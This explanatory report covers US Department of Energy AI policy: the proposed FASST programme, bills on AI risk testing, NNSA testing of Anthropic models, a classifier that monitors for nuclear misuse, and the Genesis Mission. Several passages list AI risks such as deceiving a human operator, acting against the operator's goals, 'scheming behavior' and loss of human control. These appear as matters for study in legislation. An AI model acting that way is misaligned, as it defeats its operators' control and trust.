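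In December DOE reopened the comment period until 17 February 2025, citing "overwhelming public interest", according to the Department of Energy's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024). The new deadline fell four weeks after Granholm's administration left office. DOE was still calling FASST a "proposed" initiative.

### The Department of Energy AI Act

ExecutiveGov reported that Manchin and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican senator from Alaska, introduced a bill to authorise FASST before DOE published its roadmap. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), or S. 4664, would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years. That was more than five times DOE's AI request for 2025, although Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. Slides from Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025) divided the same annual sum among the four pillars, in shares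 of $200 million to $1 billion.

The laboratories would have received much of the new work. DOE would have had them compete to set up at least eight AI research centres, each with at least $30 million a year for five to seven years. At that minimum, the centres would have cost $240 million a year, a tenth of the total. At least another tenth would have gone to education and training. DOE would also have had to hire and train at least 500 researchers, a quarter of the staff Stevens thought it needed. The senators required DOE's strategic plan to be consistent with the laboratories' 2023 report and a 2024 companion report on energy, which is further evidence that the programme came from the laboratories.

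The bill also contained far more on AI safety than SEAB's memo did. It called for research on alignment, which it defined as the field that tries to make AI systems "behave in line with human intentions". DOE would have had to run a programme to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI, in consultation with the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce and the intelligence agencies. As part of this, it would have drawn up a classification of risks that included AI's ability to:

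- reveal classified information or help produce information about nuclear weapons
- help create chemical, biological and other threats, including to power supplies and other critical infrastructure
- help write malware that could threaten national security
- undermine public trust in AI or in national security
- deceive a human operator, or otherwise act against the operator's goals
- act with little or no human involvement in ways that conflict with human intentions

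The last two items concern what an AI system might do by itself, not only what a person might do with it. It was unusual for legislators to ask an energy department to study them. But the senators set no budget or deadline for the risk programme and gave DOE no power to make companies submit their models for testing. DOE could have met the programme's most specific requirement by writing the classification.

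The bill also defined "foundation model" too narrowly. A model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to the country, or be easy to modify so that it did. Taken literally, this would have excluded a large, harmless model of the climate, although FASST was supposed to build models for science.

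The bill had a separate section on using AI to speed up federal permits for energy projects. DOE would have built tools to extract information from past environmental reviews and to help applicants prepare new ones. SEAB recommended AI for permitting in December 2024, months after the senators put it in their bill.

### Was DOE the right agency?

The main argument for giving DOE this role was that companies would not do the work. Stevens said the laboratories had asked companies, which were interested but "can't afford to do it". Fu made a similar argument about national security, where DOE could train models on classified data that companies could not simply obtain. SIIA, whose members might have been expected to favour a smaller role for government, also accepted that the market had neglected foundation models for science. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Accelerating AI Sustainability and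 Innovation at DOE* (2024) added that DOE could help meet AI's growing demand for energy, which few other agencies were equipped to do.

One objection was that DOE no longer led the field. In *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt* (2024), the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood argued that the department had to adjust to industry being ahead. SEAB had conceded in its memo that industry led in computing power. DOE still had its data and its security work, but it could have pursued both with rented or shared computers.

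Kaushik, who supported the programme, raised a security problem. If DOE trained one powerful model on large amounts of classified data, an adversary who gained access to it would have "a single point of attack" from which to extract that data. An agency can limit the damage from a stolen document by keeping its secrets in separate places, and training a single model on all of them would remove much of that protection. DOE could have reduced the risk by training separate models for separate groups of users, but each would have had less data to learn from and, by Stevens's staffing estimate, might have needed another 100 people.

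### How the plan ended

The House Science Committee sent its version of the bill, H.R. 9671, to the floor in autumn 2024, and SIIA praised the committee for doing so. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. That same month, Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required DOE to create CET.

CET was also no longer the office that consulted the public on large scientific models. In November 2025 DOE's scientific computing programme issued the next request for public input, *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025). Under a law passed that year, DOE intended to form a consortium with companies to prepare scientific data from across the laboratories. This plan resembled FASST's first pillar.

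By November 2026, FASST's old web address led to *What is Super Intelligence?*, a general Department of Energy (DOE) page with no mention of FASST. DOE promised on the page to build a platform combining its computers, scientific data and experimental facilities, much as it had under the FASST name.

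## What became of DOE's AI safety testing and its plans for shared computing?

DOE has kept some of its work on testing AI models for nuclear dangers, but the order that required a wider testing programme is no longer in force. Its plans for shared computing have done better. Most of what DOE proposed as FASST returned in November 2025 as the Genesis Mission, which now funds about 300 projects.

### The duty to test AI models

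Section 4.1(b) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required DOE to plan tools and testbeds for evaluating AI models within 270 days, and to build them as far as its budget allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to show whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or endanger critical infrastructure or energy security. They had to cover both the abilities models already had and those they would probably gain soon. DOE also had to develop guardrails against these risks. On 26 July 2024, the last of the 270 days, the White House announced that DOE had expanded its testbeds and evaluation tools.

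The nuclear tests went to the NNSA because of secrecy. US law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. An AI model could therefore generate a secret by combining published facts, and a company whose staff lacked security clearances would not know it had happened. The company could not write a proper test either, because the correct answers would be classified. The NNSA employs people who know the answers and are allowed to discuss them with each other.

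### Tests with AI companies

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, was the government's main contact with AI developers. In November 2024 it formed a task force on national security testing that included DOE and ten of the national laboratories.

Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 gave the NNSA the more specific job of developing a way to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks, using classified information where necessary. The system would combine automated tests with "red-teaming", in which experts try to provoke dangerous answers. The NNSA was also to evaluate at least two of the most capable models. The deadlines fell after Biden left office.

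The AI company Anthropic had been working with the NNSA since 2024. Anthropic does not publish the results of the NNSA's tests on its models, and said in 2025 that the NNSA gave it only high-level measurements and guidance. This protects nuclear secrets, but outsiders cannot check how thorough the tests are or how the models performed.

The NNSA and Anthropic did publish figures for a joint project, a classifier that monitors conversations with Anthropic's Claude models for signs of nuclear misuse. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier, which separates worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the harmful queries in a set of artificial test prompts,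 without flagging any harmless ones.

So the classifier missed about one harmful query in 20. That may be good enough for a monitor, since someone seriously pursuing a weapon would probably ask many questions. The perfect score on harmless prompts was less reliable, because real users talk about nuclear matters in more ways than a test set can cover. Once deployed, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic identified these as harmless using a second system that summarises groups of conversations.

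### After the order was gone

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which ended the duty in section 4.1(b). The NNSA's work with Anthropic was voluntary and did not depend on the order, and the two announced the classifier seven months after the revocation. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it as the main contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models.

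Trump created another voluntary arrangement on 2 June 2026 with his order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order concerns cyberattacks, and the National Security Agency decides which models it covers. It gives DOE no specific role and rules out mandatory licensing.

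DOE's remaining safety work therefore seems to be mainly nuclear. Celeste Maloy, a Republican representative from Utah, said in August 2026 that people in different parts of the government were evaluating the risks AI posed to nuclear information, according to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026). Maloy and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, have proposed the ATOMIC Act, which would formalize such testing by requiring large developers to let DOE's laboratories test their systems for nuclear risks before public release. The bill covers help with making a weapon, disclosure of nuclear secrets, loss of control over weapons or facilities, and related "scheming behavior" by an AI system.

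### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want to give DOE a much larger role. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), introduced in September 2025, would set up a DOE programme to test advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of human control and use by hostile states or groups. It would cover systems that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, about three years' work for a computer running at one exaflop.

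Developers could not deploy such a system without complying with the programme, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The Department of Energy AI Act of 2024 had no such requirement.

The case for compulsory tests is good, because under a voluntary system a company can refuse when it is in a hurry or expects a bad result. DOE also has secure computers and staff with security clearances. But its expertise is in nuclear weapons, so it would have to hire or borrow people who could test for loss of control. It would also be judging its own partners. OpenAI and Anthropic are among at least 24 organisations that have signed agreements to work with DOE on Genesis, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

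In September 2026 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote on their bill. They argued that swarms of AI agents had recently hacked public websites and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before its election recess. According to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026), the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections concerned electricity costs. If Congress does not pass the Hawley–Blumenthal bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce it.

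### The Genesis Mission

Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, aiming to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The order, published in the Federal Register, puts the Energy Secretary in charge of the work within DOE and the president's science adviser in charge of coordinating other agencies. Darío Gil, DOE's Under Secretary for Science, runs the programme.

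The order's central project is the American Science and Security Platform, which will link DOE's computers, data and experimental facilities. FedScoop reported that scientists would use it to train foundation models, and that AI agents would test hypotheses and automate research. For example, a chemist could find a dataset through the platform, adapt a model to it and run the model on a laboratory supercomputer or a commercial cloud. An AI agent could then choose the next experiment for a robotic laboratory, which would add its results to the data.

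In *The Genesis Mission Platform*, the Department of Energy calls the platform "one of the most exquisite scientific instruments humans have ever built". That description is premature, because Brookhaven National Laboratory was still months from finishing a prototype in February 2026, according to Zhang's *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (2026).

DOE made its first Genesis awards, worth $320 million, in December 2025. They included $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will host data and models for researchers, and $30 million for the Transformational AI Models Consortium, led by Argonne. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) pointed out that some of the awards came from competitions that had opened in 2024. Genesis therefore began partly as a new name for work DOE had already planned.

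### Twenty-six challenges

On 12 February 2026 DOE published 26 problems for Genesis to work on. IFP sorts them into six groups:

- **Basic science (8):** particle physics and cosmology, quantum algorithms, quantum systems, materials design, water prediction, robotic laboratories, particle accelerators and nuclear research facilities
- **Cost and efficiency (7):** buildings, nuclear power, fusion, underground energy resources, the electric grid, nuclear clean-up, and safety paperwork at nuclear sites
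- **National security (6):** nuclear emergencies, detecting the spread of nuclear materials, tracing their origin, weapons design and production, materials for weapons, and critical minerals
- **Manufacturing (3):** biotechnology, microelectronics and advanced manufacturing
- **Data centres (1):** new technology and its connection to the grid
- **Old records (1):** digitising eight decades of nuclear research

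Some of the Genesis Mission challenges have numerical targets. DOE wants AI to at least halve the time needed to develop nuclear reactors and to cut their operating costs by more than 50%, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). Progress on others, such as unifying physics "from quarks to the cosmos", is harder to measure.

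The overall aim of doubling productivity has the same problem. When a House committee asked Gil how to judge the programme, he named computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and the number of scientists using them. DOE could improve on all four without showing that scientists were making twice as many useful discoveries.

### The projects

In March 2026 DOE invited research teams to apply for $293 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026). Small teams could seek $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and large teams $6 million to $15 million over three years. The small teams must measure whether AI improves their research enough to justify more money, and DOE decides after about six months whether they can compete for a large award. This approach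 is sensible because the value of AI varies so much between fields.

DOE received more than 5,000 proposals, two and a half times its previous record, Gil told Axios in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). On 22 July DOE chose 278, about one in 18. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply.

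On 8 October DOE added 12 large projects worth $159 million and six small ones, bringing its first-year total to 297. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (DOE, 2026) lists a simulation of an experimental fusion device, a shared system for running particle accelerators and a tool for designing microchips that can survive in space. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that DOE also announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship that day.

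DOE now calls this work "Super Intelligence" because Trump ordered the government on 29 September to stop using the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains. The new name does not mean that the projects use a different kind of AI.

### New computers

In February 2026 Gil said there was a "massive" gap between the computing that scientists could use and what DOE had. DOE is trying to close the gap by partnering with companies. DOE slides list three machines from these partnerships: Lux, built with AMD for Oak Ridge, and Equinox and Solstice, built with Oracle and NVIDIA for Argonne. When DOE announced the Argonne machines in October 2025, it planned 10,000 NVIDIA chips for Equinox and 100,000 for Solstice.

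These partnerships differ from DOE's usual practice of buying a supercomputer and letting scientists compete for time on it. Reuters reported in October 2025 that under the AMD deal, DOE hosts the computers, the company supplies the machines and the capital, and the two share the computing power. DOE gets computers sooner and with less public money, but its partner gets some of the capacity. How far the new computers meet SEAB's call for public access will depend on how much time the companies leave for outside researchers.

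### Compared with FASST

FASST's data pillar carried over almost unchanged. A law that Trump signed in July 2025 gave DOE $150 million for work on AI models for science, mainly to clean and prepare data. Gil told the House committee that "the data is the heart of the equation", a view consistent with the plan that laboratory scientists had designed for FASST.

FASST's computing pillar also continued under Genesis, with more help from companies. FASST emphasised supercomputers that used less energy, while Genesis puts more emphasis on getting capacity quickly.

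DOE has changed the models pillar the most. Rick Stevens had planned on about 100 people for each FASST model. Most Genesis projects are far too small for that, as $750,000 would not pay for a large team for nine months, let alone the computing. Some groups are still building large scientific models, such as Brookhaven's model of nuclear and particle physics, which drew on 300 petabytes of collider data. But research teams will also use models from companies, and DOE has asked outside organisations for open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) to adapt to science, according to FedScoop's *Genesis Mission*.

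The applications pillar has grown. Genesis kept FASST's work on materials, robotic laboratories and the nuclear stockpile, and other agencies have since added challenges in health, space and defence. By July 2026 there were 33 challenges across 20 agencies, according to Apadula's *Inside the Genesis Mission Summit*, an account by a consultancy that helps clients win federal funding.

Safety has lost ground at DOE, which had presented FASST partly as a way to make AI safer. None of the 21 topics in the $293 million call was AI safety. The closest was cybersecurity for research that uses AI. The Argonne-led consortium has teams for model evaluation and for safety and security, and another group is planning how to vet the platform's users. These could become useful, but they are small parts of a programme that aims to speed up research. The consortium also has a team working on AI that improves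 itself, which makes good evaluation more important.

Two of the October projects will build AI tools for biology, one for RNA structures and the other for designing enzymes. Most uses of such tools are harmless or beneficial, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had asked DOE to test FASST's biological models for misuse, and its reasons for asking apply equally to Genesis.

### Too many goals?

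IFP supports Genesis but thinks DOE is trying to do too much. Trump's order compares the programme to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but IFP points out that that project "had one goal, not 26". It wants DOE to decide whether to prioritise the shared platform or the challenges, because a challenge such as nuclear clean-up needs the data and experts of one or two laboratories, while a general platform has to work for scientists everywhere.

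If DOE chooses the challenges, IFP advises it to pick a handful with measurable results in areas where the government has an advantage, such as basic science, classified research and the electric grid. If DOE chooses the platform, IFP advises it to focus on data from DOE's unique instruments and be more cautious about robotic laboratories and new models, where companies have moved quickly.

This is good advice, though hard for DOE to follow. Each of the 17 laboratories has its own specialities and its own supporters in Congress, so dropping a challenge could lose Genesis votes. DOE has instead expanded the list from 26 challenges to 33. Gil offers one useful way to narrow it, which is to put more computing and data into problems where a model reliably improves as it gets larger and trains on more data. The small awards could also help narrow the list, but only if DOE is willing to stop funding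 projects that fail.

### Who pays?

The order that created Genesis provided no funding. The $5 billion figure in Washenko's *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (2026) covers contributions from several agencies. By July DOE itself had awarded or offered about $613 million, roughly a quarter of what the Department of Energy AI Act would have authorised for a single year. Forty partners had promised another $800 million, but they can contribute computing time, AI services and expertise instead of cash. NVIDIA, which has an executive on SEAB, has committed computing resources and expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026).

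Critics worry that money for Genesis is coming from other research. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, welcomed Genesis at the December 2025 hearing but said cuts elsewhere in DOE would harm it. The administration had proposed cutting the Office of Science by 7%, had ended billions of dollars in grants and had "fired world-class scientists". AI models for science need new experimental data and people who can tell whether a result makes sense, so cuts to ordinary research could undermine Genesis too.

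According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil has rejected reports that DOE is diverting research funds to the programme. But IFP found that most of the money came from DOE's regular budget and from the laboratories' own research funds. The July 2025 law provided $265 million for AI at DOE, including the NNSA's share. Even if all of that went to Genesis awards, about $350 million of the $613 million must have come from elsewhere. Some of this would have gone to AI research anyway, since DOE had planned part of the work before Genesis. The rest could have supported other science.

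### Genesis in Congress

New money from Congress would ease the problem. For 2027 the administration requested $1.2 billion for an Office of AI and Quantum, which would support Genesis and build more supercomputers. The House subcommittee that funds DOE left the office out of its bill, and in July the Senate was still considering the request. Congress then put off decisions on 2027 spending until after the November elections, with a deadline of 11 December.

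Gil also wants a bipartisan law to make Genesis permanent, because a future president could revoke Trump's order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. Senators Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, discussed such a law at DOE's Genesis summit in July. According to Apadula, they also talked about the need for lasting oversight as AI agents take on more work in government and critical infrastructure.
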